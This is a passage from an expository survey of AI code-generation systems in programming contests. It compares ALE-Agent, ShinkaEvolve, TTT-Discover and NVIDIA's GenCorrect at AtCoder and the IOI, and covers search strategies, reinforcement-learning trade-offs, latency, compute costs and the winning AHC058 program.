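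Independent sampling also did poorly in ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. It matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in only two, while the batch method did so in six. Using earlier programs therefore helped here, even without an elaborate rule for choosing which ones to use.

The prompt and the formulation of a problem can matter more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve its usual circle-packing prompt, which contains expert advice, it found its best known result in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. On another problem, earlier searches had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482. A contest scaffold that starts from an expert's program or hints therefore has an advantage that a count of model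 calls does not measure.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a comparison that used 512 times as many programs as the ALE-Bench test by Gideoni and colleagues. Their system, TTT-Discover, combines revision with test-time training, which adjusts the model while it works on a problem. In each of 50 rounds, gpt-oss-120b wrote 512 programs, and training then made it more likely to write programs like the best ones. A run cost about $500. For comparison, the researchers had the unchanged model write the same total, 25,600 programs, independently. They tested both methods on two past AtCoder contests.

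| | AHC039 score | AHC058 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 566,997 | 847,674,723 |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | 848,373,282 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | not tested |
| Best of 25,600 independent programs | 554,171 | 772,429,752 |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | 848,414,228 |

TTT-Discover would have won both contests, although it did not compete under contest conditions, and on AHC039 it started from ALE-Agent's program. On AHC058, where it started from scratch, the best independently generated program scored 9% less than the human winner, so generating many programs was not enough by itself for this model on this problem.

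The AtCoder results don't separate revision from training, but an experiment on another task does. The task was to write a program that runs fast on an Nvidia H100 chip and does a calculation used in predicting protein structures. Every version of the system had the same number of attempts.

| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent programs, no training | 5,352 |
| Training without reuse of earlier programs | 5,274 |
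| Reuse of earlier programs without training | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |
| Fastest human program | 1,371 |

Reusing earlier programs cut the time by 61%, while training alone made almost no difference. Training helped once the model could build on earlier programs, and only the combination beat the fastest human. This is strong evidence for revision on a task where many small improvements add up, but it comes from one task and apparently one run of each version.

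*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) objects that TTT-Discover lacks a comparison with independent sampling using the same amount of compute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did match the number of programs, but training and longer prompts take extra compute that this count leaves out. The objection applies much less to the comparison between reuse and independent sampling, because it involves no training.

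The contrast between 50 programs and 25,600 fits the simple model at the start of this section. Under a normal distribution, the best of 50 independent programs is 2.2 SDs above the mean, and the best of 25,600 is only 4.1. A large budget therefore favours a method that can accumulate improvements. But elaborate evolutionary systems don't always do this. With the same model and 25,600 programs, OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, beat independent sampling on two of three maths problems and lost on the third. Its prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off.

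### Where evolutionary searches spend their effort

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* The tasks were six maths problems and the ten ALE-Bench problems, with 100 rounds per run. On the ALE-Bench problems, the winning program was typically only four revisions away from the starting program. Half of the runs found their best program by about the midpoint, and most of the remaining effort went into unproductive branches.

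About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted. Some of this may be sensible, because a model can test a change and then undo it. But much of it is probably wasted effort, and a search can try far fewer different ideas than its large number of programs suggests.

The researchers also used a language model to classify each change, and its labels largely agreed with a human's on a sample of 200. The most common change was adjusting a numerical setting. Changes to a program's overall structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score, but the systems made them less often. Ordinary tuning software can adjust numbers without a language model, so a scaffold could leave those adjustments to such software and use more of its model calls for structural changes.

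Some of the improvements did not carry over to AtCoder's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems where the researchers checked for it. On AHC024, OpenEvolve's changes raised its result on the private tests by 1,606 rating points. ShinkaEvolve's changes improved its public score on the same problem but lowered its private result by 1,610 points. Lange and colleagues had reported only limited overfitting for ShinkaEvolve, but they gave an average over ten problems, which can hide a large loss on one.

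### Keeping candidates different

A larger batch helps only if its programs differ in ways that affect the score. The simplest way to vary them is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that changes how a language model picks each word. The model raises the probability of every possible next word to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, they have 98.8% and 1.2% at T = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at T = 2. A high temperature produces more variety but also more mistakes, and much of the variety may be superficial, such as different variable names in the same algorithm.

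Varied prompts can change the algorithm itself. ALE-Agent's random hints direct some of the 30 child programs towards beam search and others towards faster code. ShinkaEvolve also varies the form of the request, which may be for a small edit, a complete rewrite or a combination of two programs.

Using several models protects against the weaknesses of any one. Suppose one model never finds the key idea for a problem, while another finds it in 1% of its programs. Splitting 1,000 calls evenly between them gives a 99% chance of at least one program with the idea, whereas giving them all to the first model leaves no chance. ShinkaEvolve adjusts the split as it goes, favouring models whose revisions produce large improvements. On circle packing, this did slightly better than an even split, and both did better than GPT-5-nano alone. Because GPT-5-nano is a small model, some of the gain over it may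 come from adding stronger models rather than from variety.

A scaffold can also save testing time by rejecting near-copies before testing them, although it has already used a model call to write them. ShinkaEvolve converts each program into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares the list with those of the programs on the same island. If the similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. Rejecting near-copies improved the circle-packing results substantially, while adding the language model's judgment helped little.

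TTT-Discover keeps its search varied through its choice of parents. It gives each earlier program a priority of

Q + c P √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

where Q is the best score among the program's children (or its own score if it has none), P is larger for programs with a higher rank, n counts how often the search has expanded the program or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions so far, and c sets the weight of exploration. Neglected programs gradually rise in priority as T grows. Similar formulas in game-playing systems use the average result for Q. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the maximum because a program that leads to one excellent child is valuable even if all its other children fail.

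### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This usually raises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Researchers disagree about whether it also reduces the range of problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

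In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested models on several sets of maths problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models consistently caught up and overtook them.

For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but with eight or more attempts, the original model has the higher average. With 1,000 attempts, it solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model still solves only one.

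*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found these losses concentrated on problems that the original model rarely solves. Training usually compares a small group of answers to each problem. If 1% of answers are correct, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing none. Training then has nothing to reinforce on that problem, but it still changes the model's behaviour on others. The researchers reduced the losses by training freely on problems with enough correct answers and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the rest. This preserved the rare correct answers in a study of 3,000 problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues more generally, using an idealised model of training, that every gain in pass@1 reduces pass@k.

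*AuXSpec* (2026) provides clear evidence on the other side. It describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than its starting version at every number of attempts up to 256, where it solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting version solved 85.7%. The trained model needed only eight attempts to beat that 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the starting version never did, while the starting version solved only one that the trained model didn't. The gap was shrinking by 256 attempts, but the trained model had just 11 problems left to solve, so it had little room to improve.

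These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much the model can already do. *AuXSpec* cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which long reinforcement learning expanded a model's range most where the starting model was weak. Training may give new methods to a model that has seen little of a task, while a model that already has many may mainly learn to favour the most reliable, and so lose some that occasionally solve a hard problem.

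The goal of the training matters too. Standard methods reward a high average, whereas best-of-many sampling needs one excellent result. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies training for the best of K attempts instead. TTT-Discover uses a related goal,

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is a program's score, E is the average over the model's programs, and β controls how much the best ones count. At β = 1, a program that scores 5 has about 55 times the weight of one that scores 1. On the H100 task, training for a high average reached 1,986 microseconds, barely better than the 2,061 with no training, while TTT-Discover's own goal reached 1,203.

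*Surprisal-Guided Selection* found that even this kind of training can go on too long. One or two steps worked best on its code tasks, and more steps made the model's answers too narrow. The paper suggests that long training helps mainly when good results are rare.

How much a narrower model hurts a contest scaffold depends on how well the scaffold can choose among its candidates. At the IOI, a model that writes correct programs more often makes selection much easier, which may well outweigh losing a few one-in-a-thousand solutions that the selector might miss anyway. In an AtCoder Heuristic Contest, the scaffold can measure every program's score, so it would usually pick out a rare good idea, and losing that idea would do more harm.

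## Fitting the attempts into the contest clock

A contest's time limit restricts both how much text an AI system can write and how many rounds of results it can learn from. Extra machines greatly increase the amount of text but do much less to increase the number of rounds, because the model must finish writing a program before the scaffold can request a revision.

Suppose a system has G GPUs, the chips that run language models, and each writes v tokens per second. In t seconds, the system can write

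N = G v t / L

candidates with an average length of L tokens. This length includes the model's reasoning, which is usually far longer than the program itself. With 100 GPUs at 500 tokens per second, five hours is enough for 900 million tokens, or 18,000 candidates of 50,000 tokens each.

The time for a round depends on the speed of a single response. A model writes each token after the ones before it, so a response of ℓ tokens at u tokens per second takes ℓ/u seconds, even if hundreds of other GPUs are idle. R successive rounds take about

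R (ℓ/u + w)

seconds, where ℓ is the length of the longest response that the scaffold waits for, and w is the time it spends on testing and submitting in each round. At 50 tokens per second, a response of 50,000 tokens takes 17 minutes. Five hours then has room for at most 18 rounds, even if testing and submitting take no time.

*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) observes that research on generating many responses has mostly counted tokens and ignored waiting time. The two measures can favour different methods. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 500 competition maths problems. One long response needed about a ninth as many tokens as a majority vote over many shorter ones to reach the same accuracy, but the vote was 1.6 times faster.

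The vote is faster because a GPU spends more time loading the model's parameters from memory for each token than calculating with them. Once it has loaded them, it can also calculate the next token of several other responses in almost no extra time. In the experiment, a single response ran at only 22.7 tokens per second. Going from one response to 16 in parallel raised accuracy by nearly 10% and took almost no extra time. Going to 64 added little accuracy and slowed the model slightly. Parallel sampling therefore compares better under a time limit than under a token limit, as long as the extra candidates are still useful.

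### How GenCorrect works

GenCorrect, the NVIDIA system that Ficek and colleagues built for the IOI, samples programs in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 candidates per problem in parallel, the scaffold submits 10 of them, and the official scores guide the next round. GenCluster wrote a separate batch for every subtask, but GenCorrect shows the model the whole problem and lets it choose a subtask. It therefore needs at most 1,000 candidates per problem, compared with about 32,500 for GenCluster.

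To choose the 10 submissions, the scaffold compares the text of the programs. Its measure of similarity, sim(c, z), depends on how many short sequences of code the programs c and z have in common. The scaffold starts with the program that ranks highest under some simple rules, such as whether it compiles and looks complete. It then repeatedly adds

c_next = argmax over c of min over z of [1 − sim(c, z)]

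where z runs over the programs it has already chosen. In other words, it picks the program whose closest match among those already chosen is least like it. Once it has 10 programs, it groups every other candidate with the most similar of the 10, and submits the highest-ranked program from each group.

This method is quick because the scaffold doesn't have to run the programs on test inputs or use a model to judge them. But two programs can look very different and make the same mistake, and the ranking rules don't measure whether a program gives the right answers, which GenCorrect leaves to the official judge.

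After each round, the scaffold updates the best score so far on each subtask. If A_r(t) is the best score on subtask t after round r, then

A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), best score on t in round r)

The next prompt contains these scores and a few earlier programs, including some that do well on subtasks where points are still missing. The model is instructed to pick one subtask without full marks and may discard the earlier programs. In the earlier example of finding the largest sum in a list, suppose the first 10 submissions earn the 20 points for short lists and the 30 for medium ones. The model would then write all 200 candidates in the next round to earn the 50 points for lists of up to a million numbers.

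### Gains from training and from feedback

Ficek and colleagues tested GenCorrect with two models they had trained for programming contests. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, while Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. They trained both on solutions that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had written for 22,000 past problems. They then used reinforcement learning only on Nano-CC, because they lacked the resources to do it for the larger model. The table shows average scores out of 600 on the 2025 IOI.

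| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before contest training | 130 | 273 |
| One attempt, after learning from solutions | 280 | 304 |
| One attempt, after reinforcement learning | 291 | not done |
| GenCorrect, after one round | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, after five rounds | 468 | 502 |
| Perfect selection from 200 candidates | 461 | 505 |

Training raised Nano-CC's single-attempt score by 161 points, and GenCorrect added another 177. Ultra-CC started out much better, and training added only 31 points to its score, while GenCorrect added 198. GenCorrect's combination of sampling and feedback therefore added more than training did for both models, and more than six times as much for Ultra-CC, the larger one.

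It is harder to tell how much of this came from revision. After one round, Ultra-CC's 10 submissions per problem earned 344 points, while a perfect selector would have earned about 505 from 200 candidates, so the first round evidently missed many good programs. Later rounds allowed 40 more submissions per problem, which would have raised the score even without feedback. A fairer test would compare GenCorrect with 50 submissions from 1,000 independent candidates, but Ficek and colleagues did not report one.

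The number of completed rounds mattered, though. Ultra-CC passed the gold threshold of 438 after three rounds and Nano-CC after four, so a system that ran out of time after two rounds would have missed gold with either model.

Extra rounds were much less useful on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Nano-CC solved 8.6 problems on average after one round and 9.4 after several, and Ultra-CC went from 9.0 to 9.6, with no progress after its second round. The researchers suggest that the ICPC's accept-or-reject verdicts give the model less information than IOI subtask scores do.

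### The live run at IOI 2026

In August 2026, the team ran a version of Ultra-CC during the IOI itself, before the problems were public. It had the same five hours a day and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants, used the same submission platform and had no internet access. It was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. It used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, far more computing power than any contestant had.

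The researchers had changed two parts of the method after testing it on the 2025 problems. They trained Ultra-CC on solutions by another model, GLM-5.2, which scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash and wrote shorter responses. This raised Ultra-CC's single-attempt score from 50.7% to 59.4% and shortened its average response from about 89,600 tokens to 84,200. Shorter responses save time in every round, so the model can write more candidates in the same five hours.

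They also increased the last round from 200 candidates per problem to 1,000, because the standard method had begun to level off by then. Choosing 10 programs from so many required a more careful selector. As in GenCluster, the scaffold ran all the compiled candidates on 100 inputs from model-written generators. But it then ranked them with a model-written scoring script and submitted the top 10.

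The system scored 535.4 out of 600, and a gold medal required 361.12. The best of the nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had outscored every contestant on an IOI problem set.

After the contest, they ran the standard method on the same problems five more times, with 200 candidates in every round. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The weakest run would have finished about three points behind Xu, the best contestant, so the win was likely but not certain. The 800 extra candidates per problem in the live run's last round may have helped, but its score was only 13.7 points above the average and well within the range, so one live run isn't enough to tell.

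Human contestants' scores also fell sharply from 2025 to 2026. Samadi and colleagues record that Hengxi Liu won the 2025 IOI with 591.23 points. The gold threshold that year was 77 points higher than in 2026. Ultra-CC scored 502 on the 2025 problems, 89 points behind Liu. The system improved between the two contests, but it probably also benefited from 2026 problems that people found unusually hard.

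### Trading quality for speed

For the live run, the team used a compressed copy of Ultra-CC that was faster but less accurate. Compression stores the model's parameters in about 4 bits each instead of 16, so a GPU has less to load from memory for each token. The copy also used multi-token prediction, in which a small add-on guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in one pass. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes the model that Ultra-CC is based on, notes that this reduces the number of passes through the main model but adds the work of making and checking the guesses.

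| Version of Ultra-CC | Score for one attempt, IOI 2025 | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 59.4% | 199 |
| Compressed | 53.5% | 346 |
| Compressed, with multi-token prediction | 52.9% | 699 |
| Version in the live run | 52.8% | 737 |

The live version was 3.7 times as fast as the uncompressed model and scored 6.6 percentage points lower. It differed from the version above it in two memory settings, which had little effect on speed or score.

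Compression caused almost all of the loss in accuracy, but multi-token prediction increased speed more. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of guessing and checking as lossless in theory, so the accompanying 0.6-point drop may be due to chance. Ficek and colleagues do not list a multi-token setting for the uncompressed model. If that model ran without multi-token prediction, adding it might have closed much of the speed gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

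When a scaffold uses the extra speed to write more candidates, compression helps on any subtask where p, the chance that one candidate is correct, falls by less than a factor of 3.7. Suppose the uncompressed model has p = 0.1% on a hard subtask, which gives 200 candidates an 18% chance of at least one success. If compression halves p, the compressed model's 740 candidates have a 31% chance. If compression cuts p to a fifth, their chance is only 14%. A small drop in the average score can hide a large drop on the hardest subtasks, so a scaffold's designers need to test the compressed model on those separately.

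GenCorrect, however, fixes the number of candidates at 200 or 1,000 per round, so lower accuracy is a loss unless the extra speed lets the system finish all the rounds. On a single attempt, 6.6 percentage points is about 40 points out of 600. Ultra-CC gained about the same amount on average from each round after the first on the 2025 problems. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because later rounds may recover some of the points that a weaker model misses at first. Still, they suggest that compression was probably worthwhile if it kept the system from losing two or more rounds.

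### Fourteen minutes of writing

On each day of the IOI, the live system wrote up to 200 candidates in each of four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth, for each of three problems:

3 × (4 × 200 + 1,000) = 5,400 candidates

At 84,244 tokens each, the day's candidates come to about 455 million tokens. With all 760 GPUs running at 737 tokens per second each, the system could write 560,000 tokens per second and finish them in about 14 minutes. In the full five hours, it could have written nearly 120,000 candidates.

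This calculation assumes the peak number of GPUs and the best measured speed throughout. It also uses the average response length on the 2025 problems, before compression, and the 2026 problems may have needed more reasoning. But there is a lot of slack, since even the uncompressed model could have written the same number of tokens in about 50 minutes on 760 GPUs. Writing the tokens alone would have taken all five hours only if the team had used fewer than about 127 GPUs with the uncompressed model, or 35 with the version it actually ran.

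An ordinary round could not come close to the peak speed of 560,000 tokens per second. With three problems at once, a round has only 600 candidates, fewer than the number of GPUs, so the system would have to write each one at more than 900 tokens per second, which is unrealistic for a model of this size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also warns that the model's speed depends strongly on how many responses it writes at once. In small rounds, the speed of a single response is therefore a better guide to the time needed than the machines' total capacity.

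Submitting also takes time. The IOI rules allow one submission per minute on each problem until the last 15 minutes, so each set of 10 takes at least nine minutes. Five sets take 45 minutes, or 36 if the last set is submitted in the final 15 minutes. Submitting therefore takes about three times as long as writing all the candidates at peak speed.

The next table estimates the total for five rounds, allowing 45 minutes for submissions and no time for testing. The average response is 84,244 tokens long. For a long response, the table uses 255,144 tokens, the most that Nano-CC could write during reinforcement learning. The live system's limit may have been different.

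| Tokens per second for each response | Total, waiting for average responses | Total, waiting for very long ones |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.4 hours | 14.9 hours |
| 50 | 3.1 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 100 | 1.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 200 | 1.3 hours | 2.5 hours |

Wang and colleagues measured about 25 tokens per second for a much smaller model without such techniques. At that speed, the system could not complete five rounds in time even if every response had the average length. At 50 tokens per second, it would have to stop the longest responses early. Waiting for long responses in successive rounds therefore probably limited the live run well before the volume of text did. Ficek and colleagues do not report how long each round took, which would settle this.

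It also explains why compression could help a system with so many GPUs. Loading fewer bits for each token and using multi-token prediction both speed up individual responses, which adding machines could not easily have done. Judging by the table, the fifth round was also a good place for a large batch. With 3,000 candidates instead of 600, the scaffold can make better use of GPUs that would otherwise be partly idle, and the longest response takes little more time.

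### A measured run in mathematics

NVIDIA also entered a system based on the same model in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants write proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the time and computing it used. The system wrote 384 proofs for each problem in the first round, and two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times. If no proof passed all 16 judgments, the system made 192 new attempts per round by revising up to 16 of the best proofs. It officially scored 30 points out of 42, one more than gold required.

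The whole run used 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours, or about 134 tokens per second per GPU, less than a fifth of the speed in the IOI calculation. The systems did different work on slightly different chips, so the IOI system may well have been faster. But even at 134 tokens per second, 760 GPUs could have generated a day's IOI candidates in about 75 minutes.

On the sixth problem, the search continued after the deadline and found a better proof in its eighth round, after 8 hours and 25 minutes. Rounds averaged about an hour, so only about four would fit in the official session of four and a half hours. An IOI round should be faster, since running a program on test inputs takes much less time than having a model judge a long proof. Still, judging by the IMO timings, successive rounds can use up a contest even with hundreds of GPUs.

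More time did not help much. The system had chosen all six of its submitted proofs within the first 100 minutes of each session. A later proof for the sixth problem would have raised its score from one point to four, according to mathematicians who graded it unofficially. The third problem did not improve. In the team's tests, doubling the number of attempts by one version of the model added little, while a second version solved problems that the first could not.

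### Waiting for the slowest response

The longest response in a large batch can hold up a whole round. If 199 candidates are ready after 15 minutes and the last takes 45, a scaffold that waits for all of them triples the length of the round for one more program. The scaffold can avoid this by limiting response length or by moving on when most candidates have finished.

The best token limit depends on the model. Samadi and colleagues tested four models at different limits on the 2025 IOI problems and measured Score@5,000. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, so a scaffold could have cut off its responses there without losing points. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models kept improving up to their limit of 120,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 up to its limit of 64,000. Qwen and DeepSeek did better than the gpt-oss models at short limits and worse at long ones, so the best model for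 a short contest may not be the best for a long one.

The same kind of delay probably affected ALE-Agent, which wrote 30 revisions in parallel in each round. If its seven to 11 rounds filled the four-hour limit, each took between 22 and 34 minutes. When the same model wrote one response at a time, each took about three and a half minutes. At that pace, the three or four consecutive responses needed for an ALE-Agent revision would take 10 to 14 minutes. The extra time may have come from waiting for the slowest of the 30 revisions, though limits on how fast Google's servers accept requests could also explain it.

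A tree search doesn't have to wait for a complete batch. As soon as one revision is ready, the scaffold can add it to the archive and start another from the best program available. This keeps the machines busy, but the scaffold then makes each choice from fewer results. GenCorrect is less suited to this approach because its scaffold picks 10 dissimilar programs from a complete batch.

### What the attempts cost

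GenCluster writes all its candidates in one enormous round, then uses as many tokens to rank them as it did to write them. This takes a lot of computing, but few steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. GenCorrect writes far fewer programs over more rounds. The GenCorrect token counts below are estimates based on the maximum number of candidates and their average length, and they leave out the text that the live system wrote to create tests.

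| System | Contest | Candidates | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster with gpt-oss-120b | IOI 2025 | 195,000 | 14.6 billion | 447 |
| GenCorrect with Ultra-CC | IOI 2025 | 6,000 | 0.54 billion | 502 |
| Live system | IOI 2026 | 10,800 | 0.91 billion | 535 |

On the 2025 problems, GenCorrect scored 55 points more than GenCluster with about one twenty-seventh of the tokens. But GenCorrect's model, Ultra-CC, uses 55 billion parameters for each token, while GenCluster's model, gpt-oss-120b, uses only about 5 billion. Multiplying tokens by parameters suggests that GenCluster needed only about two and a half times as much computing. The models also had different training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the higher score came from the method.

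At the compressed model's speed, 0.91 billion tokens take about 340 GPU-hours. Keeping all 760 GPUs for both five-hour sessions would have used 7,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, the IOI run would have cost between $1,700 and $38,000, excluding training. The range is wide because GPUs kept ready for the next round cost money even when they are idle until the last responses arrive or the next submission is permitted. For comparison, ALE-Agent's win in AHC058 cost about $1,300 for a single problem.

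### When a submission limit matters

A waiting time between submissions slows GenCorrect, which learns from official scores. It hardly limits an entrant in an AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), who can measure the same kind of score locally. At ALE-Agent's speed of ten seconds for 50 inputs, one machine can test 30 programs during the five-minute wait at AtCoder's 2026 World Tour Finals. Those tests total 1,500 runs, at least five times as many as a single official submission provides in a typical AHC. A scaffold can also run more local tests in the same wait by adding machines.

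The five-minute wait between submissions affects the end of a contest in which only the last submission counts, as at the World Tour Finals. An entrant who submitted a program four minutes before the deadline could not replace it, even if local tests found a better one a minute later. A scaffold should therefore make no submissions in the five minutes before its planned final one, and should send that one early enough for the upload to finish before the deadline.

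## Results in four-hour optimisation contests

Sakana AI has entered ALE-Agent in live AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHCs) under the account name fishylene, with AtCoder's permission. Sakana AI reports that in its first two contests the agent came 154th in AHC046 (top 16%) and 21st of about 1,000 contestants in AHC047 on 18 May 2025 (top 2%).

Coding time was the main constraint for the contestant arr28 in the four-hour contest AHC046, according to arr28's *コンテスト全体の解説* ("Commentary on the whole contest"). arr28 was 448th when time ran out, then kept working and reached a score that would have placed 247th. The account lists seven versions of the program. The second scored 204,033, and the next five together added 3.5%. This was arr28's first four-hour AHC, and stronger contestants work faster, but the account is consistent with Sakana AI's estimate of at most a dozen revisions.

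In AHC047, ALE-Agent climbed from 82nd place to 21st mainly by giving its simulated annealing a wider and more efficient set of changes to try. It also sped up the score calculation with a Poisson approximation. If a rare event has many chances to happen and is expected to happen λ times, the probability that it happens at least once is about 1 − e^(−λ). A short formula like this can replace a long calculation, which lets the program try more changes before its time limit.

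Sakana AI also reported that the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly wrote programs that exceeded the time limit, and kept refining code that hardly affected the score. It did worse on problems that did not suit simulated annealing, and on those where contestants have to work out a method by running experiments and studying the program's behaviour.

### A method forbidden to other contestants

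AtCoder (2025) published new usage rules on 16 June, less than a month after AHC047. The rules prohibit automatically generating many candidates with AI and selecting among them, for example with a script that sends the same prompt 100 times and compares the results. AtCoder feared that its contests would become "pay-to-win".

Contestants could still ask a chatbot for ideas, have it write code from a description, and manually resend a prompt when the code had a bug. They could also tune numerical settings automatically, as long as the tuning software did not use generative AI. So from AHC049 onwards, ALE-Agent competed against people who could use some AI help but not the agent's own method. It often placed high over the following months and first won in AHC058, on 14 December 2025, against 804 people.

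### The machines of AHC058

AHC058 resembles an "idle game", in which the player buys machines that produce the money for more machines. There are 10 types of machine, each with four levels. A level-0 machine produces apples, a level-1 machine produces level-0 machines, and so on up to level 3. Each turn, the program can pay to strengthen one machine, and the prices differ enormously. The aim is to have as many apples as possible after 500 turns.

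Higher-level machines produce apples later, but their output grows much faster. Suppose every working machine makes one item per turn. After t turns, a level-0 machine has made t apples, while a level-1 machine has led to about t²/2, a level-2 machine to t³/6 and a level-3 machine to t⁴/24. After 100 turns, that is 100 apples for level 0 and roughly four million for level 3. Near the end of the game, a new high-level machine has too little time to earn back its price, so a good plan switches to lower levels.

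Each turn, a player can buy one of 40 machines or nothing, which gives about 10^806 possible sequences, though a player could not afford most of them. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, competes on AtCoder as itigo and was 24th in the AHC world rankings. In *AHC 058 解説* ("AHC 058 commentary"), itigo (2025) explains why simulated annealing alone has trouble with the problem.

Simulated annealing improves a solution by making small random changes. It accepts a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T falls during the run so that harmful changes are accepted less often. In AHC058, a small change might replace one purchase, remove one or swap two. Such changes work well for finding when to buy each machine, but poorly for finding which type to concentrate on.

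A plan might use all its apples to buy a cheap type of machine when an expensive type would produce far more by the end. Replacing one cheap purchase with an expensive one usually fails, because there are not enough apples by that turn. Removing a few cheap purchases to save up lowers the score, because the plan does not yet include a purchase that uses the savings. The score improves only after many purchases have changed together. If the switch takes ten harmful steps in a row and the program accepts each with a probability of 10%, it gets through all ten once in 10 billion tries on average.

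### The intended solution

The setters expected contestants to choose the overall plan first and refine it afterwards. Nochide's slides describe a greedy method in which the program picks one machine as a target and buys whatever lets it afford that machine soonest. It then spends only on machines of the target's type, each time choosing the purchase that would leave the most apples at the end if it bought nothing more. There are only 40 possible targets, so the program tries them all. A longer version adds an intermediate target, which gives at most 1,600 combinations.

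Beam search can also choose the plan. Nochide's version kept 5,000 partial plans at each step and merged those that had bought the same machines in a different order. It was good at finding the right type of machine but weak at investing for the distant future, so Nochide used simulated annealing to improve the result.

The table compares Nochide's solutions with the contest's top two entries, using the scores Yuksekgonul and colleagues list for the agent and the best human.

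| Solution | Score | Place | Behind ALE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule | 454,913,997 | 680th | 46.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 828,003,211 | 46th | 2.4% |
| Greedy method with targets | 831,401,060 | 31st | 2.0% |
| The same, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12th | 0.6% |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10th | 0.5% |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5th | 0.2% |
| yosupo, the best human | 847,674,723 | 2nd | 0.08% |
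| ALE-Agent | 848,373,282 | 1st | – |

Scores near the top are very close. Annealing with no overall plan came within 2.4% of the winning score but finished 45 places behind the winner, so a contestant who can try many small improvements to a sound method can gain many places.

### What the winning program did

ALE-Agent's program also began with a greedy plan and refined it by annealing, but Sakana AI identifies several differences from the intended solution. For example, the greedy method had adjustable settings and some randomness, so the program could build various starting plans for each input instead of relying on one rule.

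It also used what Sakana AI calls "virtual power", which treats machines that are not yet running as if they already had some power. A level-2 machine produces level-1 machines, but these bring in no apples until they and the level-0 machines below them are working. A rule that counts only immediate production would therefore give the level-2 machine no value. With virtual power, a greedy rule can choose steps whose benefit comes later in the plan.

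The annealing stage made the usual small changes to single purchases, plus three kinds of large change that rebuilt much of the plan using greedy methods. One of these can replace a long run of cheap purchases with saving up for an expensive machine and making the follow-up purchases it needs. The annealing then compares the two complete plans without passing through the bad ones in between. According to Sakana AI's analysis, these large changes contributed significantly to the final score.

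A rebuilding move takes longer than swapping two purchases, and the program has only two seconds per input. ALE-Agent therefore wrote a fast simulation function, stored results in lookup tables and removed repeated calculations. Sakana AI says a person would have found this level of detail too time-consuming to work through by hand.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover system, which worked on the problem after the contest, also found a program that begins by building several plans. The program uses greedy rules with different biases and a short beam search to explore the early decisions. It scored only 0.005% higher than ALE-Agent's, so there may have been little room left for improvement.

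### Four hours and 4,773 model calls

ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours. Its first submission put it at the top of the provisional standings, and the agent then competed closely with yosupo. It retook first place about two and a half hours into the contest and held it until the end.

The late start did not disadvantage the agent, because it could score its candidates locally with AtCoder's input generator. It also left yosupo and the other contestants with no score from the agent to aim at for half of the contest.

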